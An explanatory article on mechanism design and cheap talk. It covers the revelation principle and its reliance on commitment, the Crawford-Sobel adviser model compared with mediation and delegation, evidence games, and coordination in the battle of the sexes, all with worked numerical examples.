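# Direct revelation mechanisms and cheap-talk coordination: where a designer's commitment to a goal comes from

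## Two uses of messages: reports to a binding rule and talk before acting

In a direct revelation mechanism, each participant reports some private information, such as the most they would pay for a house, and a rule fixed in advance turns the reports into an outcome. A sealed-bid auction comes close to this. Cheap talk is communication that has no direct effect on anyone's payoff, is not binding and cannot be verified. Each party then does what suits it best, as when two friends phone each other about where to have dinner.

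Direct revelation mechanisms and cheap talk both belong to game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices. Both describe how information scattered among several people affects what happens. In a mechanism, a designer writes a rule that expresses a goal, then carries it out once the messages are in. Cheap talk has no such rule, so a goal such as efficiency or fairness is met only if the parties' own choices lead to it.

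The economist Leonid Hurwicz opened the study of mechanisms in 1960. He treated an institution as a communication system in which people send messages and a rule fixed in advance assigns an outcome to every collection of messages, according to *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to the economics prize he shared that year with Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson. Markets, central plans and elections all fit this description, so economists could compare them.

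### The goal and the rule

Mechanism design starts from the goal and works back to the institution. *Mechanism Design* (Maskin, 2007) points out that whose goal it is depends on the setting. A government that supplies public goods normally also chooses how to decide on them. A seller of assets picks the auction format, and may want either to raise the most revenue or to allocate the assets to the bidders who value them most. The framers of a constitution design the electoral procedure long before anyone votes. A home buyer and a builder negotiate their own contract, so they design the mechanism that governs them.

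The notation here follows Novikov (2026), *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*. There are n agents, and agent i privately knows a type θᵢ, usually the agent's own preferences, from a set Θᵢ of possible types. X is the set of outcomes, for example every combination of who gets the house and at what price, and uᵢ(x, θᵢ) is the value of outcome x to agent i of type θᵢ. The goal is written as a social choice rule f, which gives the outcome f(θ) that ought to result for each combination of types θ = (θ₁, …, θₙ). The designer cannot apply f directly without knowing θ, so the designer sets up a mechanism, which consists of a set of messages Mᵢ for each agent and an outcome function g that turns every combination of messages into an outcome in X.

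The function f describes what the designer wants, and g describes what the designer will do. The two are easy to confuse, but they look nothing alike in an example from Maskin. An energy authority must choose gas, oil, nuclear power or coal for two consumers, Alice and Bob. The consumers know which of two possible states the world is in, but the authority doesn't. From best to worst, Alice ranks the sources gas, oil, coal, nuclear in state 1 and nuclear, gas, coal, oil in state 2. Bob ranks them nuclear, oil, coal, gas in state 1 and oil, gas, coal, nuclear in state 2. The authority wants both consumers to get their first or second choice, which means oil in state 1 and gas in state 2.

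Suppose the authority asks each consumer for the state and tosses a coin between oil and gas if they disagree. Alice prefers gas to oil in both states, so she always answers "state 2". Bob prefers oil to gas in both, so he always answers "state 1". The coin decides every time and the authority gets what it wants half the time. Maskin's alternative never mentions the state. Alice chooses Top or Bottom while Bob chooses Left or Right, and the authority delivers the source in the matching cell:

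| | Bob: Left | Bob: Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice: Top** | oil | coal |
| **Alice: Bottom** | nuclear | gas |

In state 1, Left is better for Bob whatever Alice does, and Alice's best reply is Top, which gives oil. In state 2, Bottom is better for Alice whatever Bob does, and Bob's best reply is Right, which gives gas. The authority reaches its goal in both states without learning anything beforehand. But it must be ready to deliver nuclear power or coal, which it does not want in either state. If Alice expected the authority to supply gas instead of the promised nuclear power, she would choose Bottom in state 1 and the scheme would fail.

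A direct revelation mechanism is the special case in which the message is a report of the agent's type, so that Mᵢ = Θᵢ, and the designer applies f to the reports. Whether this achieves the goal depends on whether people report truthfully. The incentive constraint says that no agent can gain from a false report θ′ᵢ:

uᵢ(f(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ), θᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(f(θ′ᵢ, θ₋ᵢ), θᵢ) for every agent i, all types θᵢ and θ′ᵢ, and all reports θ₋ᵢ by the others.

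In this form honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning that it is best whatever the others report. A weaker version, the Bayesian one, requires the inequality only on average over the others' types, given that they report honestly:

E[uᵢ(f(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ), θᵢ) | θᵢ] ≥ E[uᵢ(f(θ′ᵢ, θ₋ᵢ), θᵢ) | θᵢ].

Truthful reporting is then an equilibrium, meaning that no agent gains by changing only its own strategy. A mechanism with this property is called incentive compatible.

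The constraint can rule out a natural rule for trade. Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, considers one seller, to whom an object is worth $0 or $80, and one buyer, to whom it is worth $100 or $20, with even odds in each case. A natural rule has them trade whenever the buyer values the object more, at a price halfway between the two reported values. A seller with value $0 who reports honestly sells at $10 or $50, for an expected profit of $30. By claiming $80, the same seller trades only if the buyer's value is $100, but at a price of $90, for an expected profit of $45, so the rule is not incentive compatible.

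Myerson's repair keeps the price of $50 when both sides are eager to trade (values $0 and $100). When only one side is eager, the price leaves that side a profit of $20, and the trade goes ahead with probability 5/6. The eager seller now expects $33.33 from either honesty or lying, so honesty is an equilibrium. The drawback is a 1/12 chance that a trade worth making does not happen. Whoever runs the rule must let such a trade fail while knowing that both parties would like it. If the parties expected it to go through anyway, the eager seller would expect $35 from honesty and $40 from lying, and the reports would be worthless again.

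### The revelation principle and what it takes for granted

There are endlessly many possible mechanisms, including ones with several rounds of bidding or odd messages such as "Top" and "Left". The revelation principle lets a designer ignore nearly all of them, because an incentive compatible direct mechanism can reproduce any equilibrium outcome of any mechanism. Allan Gibbard formulated the first version in 1973, and several economists, including Myerson, independently extended it later in the decade.

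The proof takes a few lines. Take any mechanism with outcome function g, and any equilibrium of it, in which agent i of type θᵢ sends the message mᵢ\*(θᵢ). Now let the agents report their types instead, and let the designer work out the messages they would have sent and apply g to them:

f(θ₁, …, θₙ) = g(m₁\*(θ₁), …, mₙ\*(θₙ)).

Suppose agent i, of type θᵢ, could gain by reporting θ′ᵢ. In the original mechanism, the same agent could then have gained by sending mᵢ\*(θ′ᵢ) instead of mᵢ\*(θᵢ). But m\* was an equilibrium, so no such gain exists. Truthful reporting is therefore an equilibrium of the direct mechanism, and it leads to the same outcomes as the original. As Myerson puts it, "nobody can gain by lying to himself", because the designer now does any shading or lying on the agents' behalf.

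The proof assumes commitment in the line that defines f. Commitment means the designer is held to a rule after the messages are in, even when breaking it would then be to the designer's advantage. The direct mechanism shows the designer the types, but the designer must act as if they had seen only the messages from the original mechanism. Suppose a shop offers a lamp at $50. A customer who would pay $60 and a customer who would pay $100 both answer "yes", so the shop cannot tell them apart. In the equivalent direct mechanism, the second customer reports "$100" and still pays $50. If the shop were free to use the report, it would ask for $100, and a customer who foresaw this would not report truthfully. The revelation principle in its usual form therefore fails when the designer can make only short-term commitments, a case that *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment* (2018) studies.

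Economists often state the commitment assumption in only a word or two. In *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle*, Whitmeyer (2026) has a principal who "designs (and commits to)" a mechanism. Hancart (2025), in *The (No) Value of Commitment*, calls commitment a strong assumption that is sometimes hard to justify. Being able to commit never makes a designer worse off, since a committed designer can always copy what it would have done without commitment, but it may not help either. In Hancart's model of a principal and an agent with finitely many strategies, commitment adds nothing if the best payoff available to the principal changes without jumps as the principal adjusts the mechanism around its optimum. Where that payoff does jump, a small change in the mechanism can lead the agent to respond quite differently, and commitment may then be valuable.

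The proof shows that truthful reporting is an equilibrium of the direct mechanism, but it also leaves open whether there are others. A mechanism partially implements a goal if some equilibrium gives the desired outcome, and fully implements it if every equilibrium does. (Novikov also defines weak implementation, for goals that accept several outcomes. It coincides with full implementation when there is one desired outcome for each combination of types.) Whatever determines which of several equilibria people play is called equilibrium selection.

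Whitmeyer gives a small example in which this matters. Two agents each have type 0 or 1 and report 0 or 1, and the outcome is the pair of reports. Both agents get 0 if both are honest or both lie, and −1 if only one lies. Honesty by both is an equilibrium, and so is lying by both, which is worse for the principal. The principal can eliminate the bad equilibrium by adding a third message, C, with consequences that make C better for the agents than lying and, once lying is ruled out, honesty better than C. A direct mechanism cannot include C, because it has exactly as many reports as types. Whitmeyer uses this to prove that replacing every mechanism with a direct one is harmless in all environments only if the principal judges each mechanism by its best equilibrium.

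That assumption is optimistic, and the problem is not confined to constructed cases. In a double auction, the buyer and the seller each name a price and trade if the buyer's is higher. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cites a finding that this procedure has infinitely many equilibria, ranging from the best outcome that private information allows to no gains at all. Whitmeyer also shows that payments can make honesty the only equilibrium of a direct mechanism, at almost no cost to the principal, if types are independent, each agent's payoff depends only on its own type, and money enters payoffs additively.

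### Talk with no outcome function

Removing the outcome function from a mechanism leaves a cheap-talk game. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky 2024), from a course at MIT, sets out a version in which a sender learns the type θ and sends a message m. A receiver, who doesn't know θ, hears m and then chooses an action a. The sender's payoff is u_S(a, θ) and the receiver's is u_R(a, θ). The talk is cheap because the message appears in neither payoff. If α(m) is the action that follows message m, then in an equilibrium the sender picks, for each θ, a message that maximises u_S(α(m), θ), and the receiver picks, after each m, an action that maximises the expected value of u_R(a, θ) given what m reveals.

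So α takes the place of g in a mechanism, but it isn't fixed in advance. The receiver chooses the best action for themselves after hearing the message. Wolitzky distinguishes cheap talk from models in which the receiver screens or delegates by the receiver's inability to commit to a map from messages to actions, and notes that such a commitment makes more outcomes attainable. Cheap talk must satisfy both the speaker's and the receiver's incentives.

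Every cheap-talk game has a babbling equilibrium, in which messages don't affect the receiver's action. If the sender's messages are unrelated to θ, the receiver does best to ignore them and act on prior beliefs. If the receiver ignores all messages, the sender has no reason to prefer one to another and may as well send messages unrelated to θ.

Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, find the babbling equilibrium absurd in some settings. In their example, Sally knows whether her ability is high or low, while the Rayco Corporation considers the two equally likely. Rayco wants to give her a demanding job if her ability is high and an undemanding one if it is low, and in the first version of the example Sally wants the same. She has no reason to lie, so she reports her ability truthfully and Rayco believes her. There is also a babbling equilibrium, in which Rayco ignores everything she says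 and always offers the undemanding job. But this requires Rayco to treat a plain English sentence as meaningless when Sally has every reason to mean it, and people who share a language do not behave like that. For Farrell and Rabin, the ordinary meaning of words has much to do with which equilibrium people play. A listener starts from the literal meaning and then asks why the speaker would want it believed.

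They close by comparing cheap talk with mechanism design, observing that every cheap-talk equilibrium is an incentive compatible mechanism. Let σ(θ) be the message that type θ sends, and let f(θ) = α(σ(θ)). The sender's choice of message was optimal, so u_S(f(θ), θ) ≥ u_S(f(θ′), θ) for every other type θ′, which is the incentive constraint again. The reverse does not hold, because an incentive compatible mechanism may prescribe actions that a receiver who isn't bound by it would refuse to take.

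Farrell and Rabin give two other differences between mechanism design and ordinary talk. The first is that ordinary talk usually lacks a mediator, a trusted party that collects reports and sends back recommendations but cannot enforce them. A mediator can promise each side to pass on its information only if the other side's report makes that harmless, which two people talking directly may be unable to do. Under some conditions, though, conversation among the participants can replace the mediator. They call the second difference more fundamental. In mechanism design someone has structured the communication for the problem at hand, whereas ordinary talk relies on conventional language and a sceptical listener.

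Farrell and Rabin's right-to-silence game shows how much that structure can matter. Sally knows which of two jobs is worth doing. Rayco can hire her for Job 1, for Job 2, or as a well-paid manager who decides for herself. The right job gives Sally 2 and Rayco 5, the wrong job gives them 1 and −2, and the manager's post gives them 3 each. If a mechanism offered only the two jobs, Sally would tell the truth, since she prefers the right job to the wrong one. In conversation, however, she can say "I won't tell you before you hire me as manager", and if Rayco thinks the two jobs are equally likely to be the right one, it does best to hire her as manager. Farrell and Rabin grant that Rayco would like to commit to hiring her for Job 1 unless she asks for Job 2. Without commitment, carrying out that threat is not in Rayco's interest once she has declined to answer.

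### Sally, Rayco and a payment of 1

In Farrell and Rabin's second job example one number changes. Perhaps because the demanding job is better paid and performance is hard to monitor, Sally now wants it whatever her ability. Each cell gives Sally's payoff and then Rayco's:

| | Demanding job | Undemanding job |
|---|---|---|
| **High ability** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Low ability** | 2, 0 | 1, 3 |

A low-ability Sally would also claim high ability, so the claim carries no information and Rayco still considers high and low ability equally likely. The demanding job has an expected value to Rayco of ½ · 1 = 0.5 and the undemanding one ½ · 3 = 1.5, so Rayco gives Sally the undemanding job. Her expected payoff is 0.5, and their combined expected payoff is 2. If Sally has high ability, this job is worth nothing to her or to Rayco.

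Now suppose the payoffs are money and there is a binding rule. If Sally says "high", she gets the demanding job. If she says "low", she gets the undemanding job and Rayco pays her 1. A low-ability Sally receives 1 + 1 = 2 for telling the truth and 2 for lying, so she gains nothing by lying. A high-ability Sally receives 2 for telling the truth and 0 + 1 = 1 for lying. Telling the truth is therefore an equilibrium, and Sally gets the right job whatever her ability. The total payoff is 3 when her ability is high and 4 when it is low, so the expected total rises from 2 to 3.5.

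With a payment of exactly 1, the rule implements the right assignment only partially, because a low-ability Sally is indifferent and might say "high". A payment of 1.1 makes honesty strictly better for both types, so the rule implements the assignment fully.

Rayco does not gain from the rule. With the payment of 1 it expects ½ · 1 + ½ · (3 − 1) = 1.5, the same as without the rule, and at 1.1 it is slightly worse off. The whole gain goes to Sally, whose expected payoff rises from 0.5 to 2. Rayco also would not follow the rule voluntarily. Once Sally has said "low", Rayco would willingly give her the undemanding job, which it prefers for someone of low ability, but it would rather keep the money. The payment is therefore the only part of the rule that needs enforcing when the reports are true. If a low-ability Sally expects Rayco not to pay, she will say "high", and her report will again convey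 no information.

Rayco could instead charge Sally 1 for the demanding job. Honesty would again be an equilibrium and the expected total would again be 3.5, but Rayco would expect 2.5 and Sally 1. The incentive constraint restricts only the gap between Sally's payment after "low" and after "high", which must lie between 1 and 2. Who collects the gain depends on the designer's goal. If Sally pays the charge when she makes her claim, Rayco has no promise left to break, since it wants able people in the demanding job anyway. Her message is then a costly signal rather than cheap talk.

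Rayco and Sally might not arrive at a good contract if left to write one themselves. Geffner (2026), in *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments*, studies binding payments that the players choose before the sender learns the facts. These payments depend on the receiver's action and on the facts, which are verified afterwards, whereas the payment to Sally depended on her words. If the receiver commits first and the sender second, an equilibrium with the highest possible total always exists, but the worst equilibrium can be worse than anything in the original game without payments. Similarly, Rayco cannot guarantee its goal by binding itself to the payment alone. Suppose it commits to pay 1 for the word "low" but stays free to choose the job. There is then a babbling equilibrium in which Sally says "low" whatever her ability, takes the undemanding job and collects 1, which leaves Rayco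 with 0.5.

The goal and the commitment are therefore separate inputs. An enforceable contract could specify either a payment to Sally or a charge on her, and a sincere wish for the larger total does not by itself make Rayco pay. In the version with the payment, the goal is the larger total, which nobody in the example privately aims for. Rayco hands out the job and the money, and an enforceable contract binds it to that goal. The same three questions apply to other arrangements, from an auction to a conversation about where to meet: whose goal the messages serve, who chooses the outcome once the messages are in, and what binds that party to the goal.

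## An adviser who wants more than the decision-maker does

Sally wanted the demanding job whatever her ability, so Rayco learned nothing from what she said. Many advisers disagree less with the people they advise. A division manager who knows how profitable a new plant would be may want it slightly larger than the firm's owner does, but the owner can still learn something from what the manager says. Crawford and Sobel (1982) built the standard model of such advice in *Strategic Information Transmission*. Later authors kept the two parties and their preferences and changed only who decides and what binds them, so the arrangements can be compared numerically.

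The adviser's type is a number θ, called the state, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The decision-maker doesn't know θ and chooses an action a, such as the size of the plant. The decision-maker wants a to equal θ and loses (a − θ)². The adviser wants a to equal θ + b, where the bias b is 0.1 here, and loses (a − θ − 0.1)². Neither can pay the other. The goal is to minimize the decision-maker's expected loss.

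### What talk achieves

Without communication, the decision-maker's best choice is the average state, 0.5. The expected loss is then the variance of θ, 1/12, or about 0.0833.

Talk improves on this, but it can't be exact. If the decision-maker took every number at face value, an adviser who saw 0.4 would say 0.5. If the decision-maker subtracted 0.1 to correct for this, the adviser would say 0.6. Crawford and Sobel proved that in every equilibrium the adviser in effect reports only which of several intervals contains θ. (The theorem is correct, but Kono and Kandori (2021), in their *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel*, had to repair the proof.)

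With two intervals, let c be the point that divides them. The decision-maker chooses the middle of the lower interval, c/2, after hearing "low" and the middle of the upper one, (1 + c)/2, after hearing "high". An adviser who sees exactly c must be indifferent between these actions, so the adviser's favourite action, c + 0.1, must lie halfway between them:

c + 0.1 = ½ [c/2 + (1 + c)/2], which gives c = 0.3.

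The two actions are therefore 0.15 and 0.65. An adviser who sees 0.25 wants 0.35, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, and so willingly says "low". An interval of length s adds s³/12 to the expected loss, so the total is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12 = 0.0308.

The upper interval is 0.4 longer than the lower one. The same indifference condition makes each interval 4b longer than the one below it, so three intervals would need a total length of more than 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 and do not fit. Up to seven intervals fit when the bias is 0.01, and babbling is the only equilibrium when it is 0.25 or more. Crawford and Sobel also showed, under assumptions that this example meets, that before the adviser learns θ, both parties prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals. Babbling is still an equilibrium, so the figure of 0.0308 assumes that they play the two-interval equilibrium instead.

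### A mediator without power

Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009), in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, worked out how much a mediator could help when the decision-maker is free to ignore the mediator's recommendations. A mediator who only passed on the adviser's reports, or left out some of the detail, would be useless here because the adviser could do the same alone, so a useful mediator has to add noise.

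At a bias of 0.1, their formulas give the following scheme:

| Adviser's report | Recommendation 125 times in 126 | Recommendation 1 time in 126 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.04 to 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 0.32 to 1 | 0.66 | 0.10 |

A decision-maker who hears 0.18 or 0.66 knows which interval θ lies in and wants its midpoint, which is what the mediator recommends. The recommendation of 0.10 comes from reports below 0.04 and occasionally from a much higher state, so the average state behind it is exactly 0.10 and the decision-maker follows it. If it came only from reports below 0.04, the decision-maker would choose 0.02 instead. Every adviser with a state above 0 would then prefer 0.18 and report a higher state, and the lowest interval would disappear. The expected loss under the mediator's scheme is 0.0300. *Noisy talk*, by Blume, Board and Kawamura, shows that an unreliable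 channel with the right amount of noise does equally well.

The mediator lowers the decision-maker's expected loss, L, by only 0.0008 compared with cheap talk, and Goltsman and colleagues prove that no mediator can get L below b(1 − b)/3, which is 0.03 here. To see why, let ℓ(0) be the adviser's expected loss when θ = 0. A decision-maker who is free to choose the action always picks the average state given what they have heard, so the average action is ½, the average of a·θ is ⅓ − L, and the adviser's expected loss is L + b².

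The adviser's honesty gives a second expression for the same loss. When an honest report is optimal, the adviser's loss changes with θ at the rate 2(θ + b − a), where a is the average action in that state. Adding up these changes from 0 and averaging over all states gives ℓ(0) + b − 2L. Setting the two expressions equal yields

L = [b(1 − b) + ℓ(0)] / 3.

With b = 0.1, the formula becomes L = 0.03 + ℓ(0)/3. At θ = 0 the adviser wants an action of 0.1. Babbling leads to 0.5, so ℓ(0) = 0.16 and L = 0.0833. Talk with two possible messages leads to 0.15, so ℓ(0) = 0.0025 and L = 0.0308. The mediator leads to exactly 0.1, so ℓ(0) = 0 and L = 0.03. The formula applies to every arrangement that leaves the decision-maker free to choose the action, including longer conversations. For biases of up to 1/8, two rounds of direct talk do as well as the best mediator, so 0.0308 is the best result only when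 the adviser sends a single message.

### Binding the action

The decision-maker can get below 0.03 only by giving up the freedom to choose how to act on what they learn. Bengt Holmström began the study of such commitments in 1977. *Relational Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2004) recounts his insight that delegating a decision to an agent is equivalent to asking the agent for information and promising to use it in a particular way. Melumad and Shibano (1991), in *Communication in Settings with No Transfers*, solved for the best promise when states are uniformly distributed. Goltsman and colleagues showed that an arbitrator, their term for a third party with binding powers, cannot improve on that promise by randomising. Randomising would make honesty easier to obtain, but here the harm to the decision-maker outweighs that benefit.

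The best rule lets the adviser choose any action up to a cap k. If θ is below k − 0.1, the adviser picks θ + 0.1, which costs the decision-maker 0.01. In higher states the adviser picks k. The expected loss is

0.01(k − 0.1) + [(1 − k)³ + 0.1³] / 3,

which is smallest when (1 − k)² = 0.01, so k = 0.9. The loss is then 0.0080 + 0.0007 = 0.0087.

In the equivalent direct mechanism, the adviser reports θ and the rule prescribes θ + 0.1 for reports up to 0.8 and 0.9 for all higher ones. When θ is at most 0.8, an honest report gives the adviser their favourite action. When θ is above 0.8, the adviser wants an action above 0.9, but no report produces one, so honesty is optimal in every state.

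Suppose the adviser truthfully reports 0.4. The rule prescribes 0.5, but the decision-maker now knows the state is 0.4 and wants an action of 0.4. Breaking the rule would reduce the decision-maker's loss from 0.01 to zero. An adviser who expected this would report 0.5 instead, and their exchange would be cheap talk again.

Delegation removes part of this temptation. In the direct mechanism, a report of 1 leads to an action of 0.9, although the decision-maker would then prefer 1. Under delegation, an adviser who picks 0.9, the cap on the permitted range, reveals only that the state is at least 0.8. The average of those states is 0.9, so the decision-maker does not want to change the action. Below the cap the temptation remains, because a choice of 0.5 reveals that the state is 0.4, just as a report would.

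| Arrangement | Decision-maker's expected loss | Adviser's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| No talk | 0.0833 | 0.0933 |
| Cheap talk, one message | 0.0308 | 0.0408 |
| Mediator | 0.0300 | 0.0400 |
| Adviser decides without limit | 0.0100 | 0 |
| Adviser decides up to 0.9 | 0.0087 | 0.0027 |

Cheap talk brings the largest reduction in the decision-maker's expected loss, 0.0525 compared with no communication. The best binding rule reduces the loss by a further 0.0222, and a mediator achieves only about 4% of that further reduction. A mediator changes what the decision-maker knows but cannot control how the decision-maker uses it. The average action therefore equals the average state, and the adviser stays honest only because the messages are vague. Under the binding rule, the average action is 0.58 while the average state is 0.5. In return for this concession of 0.08, the decision-maker gets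 an action that follows the state closely up to 0.8.

When the bias b is below ¼, the decision-maker loses less by handing the decision entirely to the adviser (b²) than by using the best mediator (b(1 − b)/3). In *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, Dessein (2002) found that full delegation beats talk for many distributions of the state. Keeping a right of veto typically makes the decision-maker worse off, unless the conflict of interest is extreme.

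The cap serves the decision-maker's goal. A designer who counted both parties' losses equally would remove it, because the total loss is 0.0113 with the cap and 0.0100 without it. The informed party gains from being consulted in this example, but that isn't always true. Melumad and Shibano found that with other preferences and enough disagreement, communication helps the decision-maker and hurts the informed party, whether or not the decision-maker can commit.

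The adviser could also make the promise. If something held the adviser to reporting θ truthfully and left the decision-maker free, the decision-maker would choose θ and lose nothing. The adviser would lose 0.01, a quarter of the loss under cheap talk. The adviser loses so much more under cheap talk because it is free to exaggerate. Goltsman and colleagues point out that a loss of 0.01 is the best an adviser can do against a free decision-maker.

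### What could hold the decision-maker to the rule

Courts enforce an arbitrator's decision against a reluctant party, but inside a firm the owner can usually overrule a manager. Alonso and Matouschek quote a description of delegated decision rights as "loaned, not owned". *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2010) describes the same problem in a model where an adviser recommends one of several projects. Delegating the choice is better for the decision-maker than any talk that influences the decision, but only if the decision-maker can commit not to overrule the adviser, and afterwards the decision-maker would often like to overrule.

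Alonso and Matouschek derive the commitment from repetition. The decision-maker meets a new adviser in each period, and the state becomes public afterwards, so everyone can see whether the decision-maker kept to the rule. If the decision-maker breaks it, later advisers offer only cheap talk. The decision-maker values a payoff next period at δ times the same payoff now. Breaking the rule saves at most 0.01 once. Keeping it saves 0.0222 in every later period, which is worth 0.0222 · δ/(1 − δ) now. The decision-maker therefore keeps the rule if δ is at least about 0.31.

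A less patient decision-maker can keep a smaller promise. Suppose the adviser may choose only 0.1, 0.3 or 0.7. The adviser picks 0.1 for states below 0.1, 0.3 for states between 0.1 and 0.4, and 0.7 for the rest. The decision-maker would prefer 0.05 when the adviser picks 0.1, and 0.25 when the adviser picks 0.3. Breaking the promise in either case reduces the loss by only 0.05² = 0.0025, so a δ of about 0.21 is enough to prevent it. Yet the expected loss is 0.0213, far below what any mediator can achieve. Alonso and Matouschek show that a menu of separate options is best whenever the largest departure the decision-maker can credibly make from their own preferred action is smaller than the bias.

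### When the adviser can show evidence

So far nobody could check what the adviser said, and the decision-maker could reward precise information only by conceding on the action. When the informed party can show evidence, commitment may add nothing. *Evidence Games* (Hart, Kremer and Perry, 2015) gives the example of a professor negotiating a salary with a dean. The professor wants as much as possible, and the dean wants to pay what the professor is worth, with a loss equal to the square of any error. With probability ½ the professor has no evidence and an expected value of 60. With probability ¼ the professor has positive evidence and a value of 90, and with probability ¼ negative evidence and a value of 30. The professor can hide evidence but can't forge it.

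Suppose first that the dean decides after seeing the evidence. A professor with positive evidence shows it and gets 90. One with negative evidence hides it, so a silent professor is worth 60 with probability ⅔ and 30 with probability ⅓. The dean pays a silent professor the expected value, 50.

Now suppose the dean commits in advance to a salary for each case. A professor with negative evidence will show it only if doing so pays at least as much as silence. But that professor is worth 30 and one with nothing to show is worth 60, so paying more for the evidence would give the less valuable professor the higher salary. The dean therefore does best to pay the same in both cases, and the best common salary is again 50.

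Hart and colleagues prove that the outcome is the same with and without commitment under these conditions:

- Every type of agent prefers a higher reward.
- For each type there is a right reward, and the principal wants to be as close to it as possible.
- The agent can reveal all of the evidence or only part of it, and the whole truth has a slight advantage. An agent who would get the same reward either way reveals everything, and there is a tiny chance that the agent reveals everything regardless.

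The advantage for the whole truth rules out some babbling equilibria in which the dean ignores all evidence. The result holds mainly because an agent with more evidence can imitate one with less, but not the reverse. A principal can therefore separate them only by paying more to the agent with more evidence, which is worthwhile only if that agent deserves more. In that case the principal would pay more even without commitment. Hart and colleagues apply this to the right to remain silent and argue that courts should be allowed to draw adverse inferences from a defendant's silence.

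Commitment becomes valuable again if one type wants more only up to a point. In another of their examples, a professor worth 60 has no evidence and wants as much as possible. An equally likely professor worth 30 has negative evidence and wants a salary close to 50, because higher pay would bring unwelcome duties. Without commitment, if only the second professor showed evidence, the dean would pay 30 for evidence and 60 for silence. The second professor would then prefer silence, so both stay silent and get 45, and the expected squared error is 225. If the dean can commit to paying 35 for evidence and 65 for silence, the second professor's salary is 15 away from 50 either way, so he is willing to show the evidence. The error falls to 25. After seeing whether the professor shows evidence, however, the dean would rather pay 30 for evidence and 60 for silence.

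Elchanan Ben-Porath, Eddie Dekel and Barton Lipman found a more general condition in 2021, which Lipman (2023) explains in *Hotelling Lectures*. Suppose both sides have finitely many strategies, and the principal has an optimal rule that gives her the same payoff whichever best reply the agent uses. Then the game without commitment has an equilibrium that is just as good for the principal. In the dean's original problem, a professor with negative evidence gets 50 with or without showing it, so the dean's payoff is the same either way. In the version with salaries of 35 and 65, the dean's error would rise from 25 to 625 if the indifferent professor stayed silent.

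The proof starts from an optimal rule R and a restricted game in which the agent may use only best replies to R, while the principal may use any strategy. In an equilibrium of this game, the principal plays a best response S to the agent's strategy. If R is also a best response, then R and the agent's strategy form an equilibrium without commitment. If it is not, S earns the principal strictly more than R against the agent's strategy. The principal could then commit to playing S with a small probability and R otherwise. With finitely many strategies, a small enough probability leaves the agent's strategy optimal, so the principal earns more than under R, which contradicts R's optimality.

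Whether commitment helps also depends on the principal's payoff. In an example of Lipman's, a principal guesses a number from 1 to 1,000, and the agent who knows the number always wants a higher guess. The agent can prove any number except 1,000, which is twice as likely as each of the others. If only an exact guess counts, a principal without commitment guesses 1,000 after silence. Every agent therefore stays silent, and the guess is right 2 times in 1,001. If the principal commits to guessing 0 after silence, every agent who has proof shows it, and the guess is right 999 times in 1,001. If the principal's loss is instead the square of the error, this commitment is a mistake, because the guess is off by 1,000 when the number is 1,000. The best guess after silence is then about 62, and the principal chooses it without any commitment.

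Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman extended the result to several agents in 2019. Suppose a dean has one post to give to one of several departments, each of which wants it and can prove things only about its own candidate. Under the best rule, the dean picks a favoured department and a threshold. The favoured department gets the post unless another department proves a value above the threshold, in which case the post goes to the department with the highest proven value. The dean doesn't need to commit to this rule in advance, because it gives the same choice the dean would make after seeing the evidence.

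These results assume that people hide bad news whenever doing so raises their reward. Osun and Ozbay tested the prediction in an experiment, reported in *Evidence Games: Lying Aversion and Commitment*, and found that commitment did change the outcome, raising the informed party's reward and making the other party's assessments more accurate. They explain this by suggesting that some people dislike lying enough to reveal negative evidence even when it lowers their reward. Suppose the professor with negative evidence would give up as much as 15 to avoid hiding it. Without commitment, the dean would pay 30 for the evidence and at least 50 for silence, so the professor would still hide it. If the dean can commit to paying 40 for the evidence and 55 for silence, the professor will reveal it, and the expected squared error falls from 150 to 37.5.

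## Two people with different tastes choosing where to meet

In the adviser's problem one party had the information and the other chose the action. When two people arrange to spend an evening together, both of them act, and either can ruin the plan by going somewhere else. The usual model is a game called the battle of the sexes. Pat and Chris work in different places, and each must go to either an opera or a prize fight. Both want to spend the evening together, but Pat prefers the opera and Chris the fight. Farrell and Rabin give the game these payoffs, with Pat's first:

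| | Chris: opera | Chris: fight |
|---|---|---|
| **Pat: opera** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Pat: fight** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Each person knows the other's taste, so for now there is no private information to report. They lack a shared expectation about where to go, and meeting at the opera and meeting at the fight are both equilibria. A designer who wanted them to meet without favouring either could choose the place by tossing a fair coin, which would give each an expected payoff of 1.5.

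### Competing announcements

Suppose they cannot talk and differ only in their tastes, so each goes to their own favourite with the same probability p. Chris is at the opera with probability 1 − p and at the fight with probability p. Pat is willing to randomise only if both choices are equally good, which requires 2(1 − p) = p, so p = ⅔. They meet on only four evenings in nine, and each has an expected payoff of ⅔.

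Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, worked out how much talk improves on this. His players are two firms considering a market with room for only one. Each wants to be the one that enters, but would rather see the other enter than have both stay out. Rasmusen (2001), in *Notes on Item 30*, points out that this last preference is unusual, since a firm that stays out of a market ordinarily earns the same whether or not another firm enters. The preference makes sense if the two firms also compete elsewhere and entering raises the entrant's costs there. If one firm says "In" and the other says "Out", the first enters and the second stays out.

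*A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk* (Crawford 1998) describes the two assumptions the model depends on. The players use the same strategy, because they have no way to know which of them should give way. They also share a language, so they take literally the first pair of announcements that fits an equilibrium and ignore all others.

Pat and Chris each name a place at the same moment. If they name the same place, they go there. If not, they choose as they would have without talking, and each has an expected payoff of ⅔. When Chris names the fight with probability q, Pat expects ⅔q + 2(1 − q) from naming the opera and q + ⅔(1 − q) from naming the fight. These are equal at q = 0.8, so each names their own favourite four times in five and has an expected payoff of 0.93.

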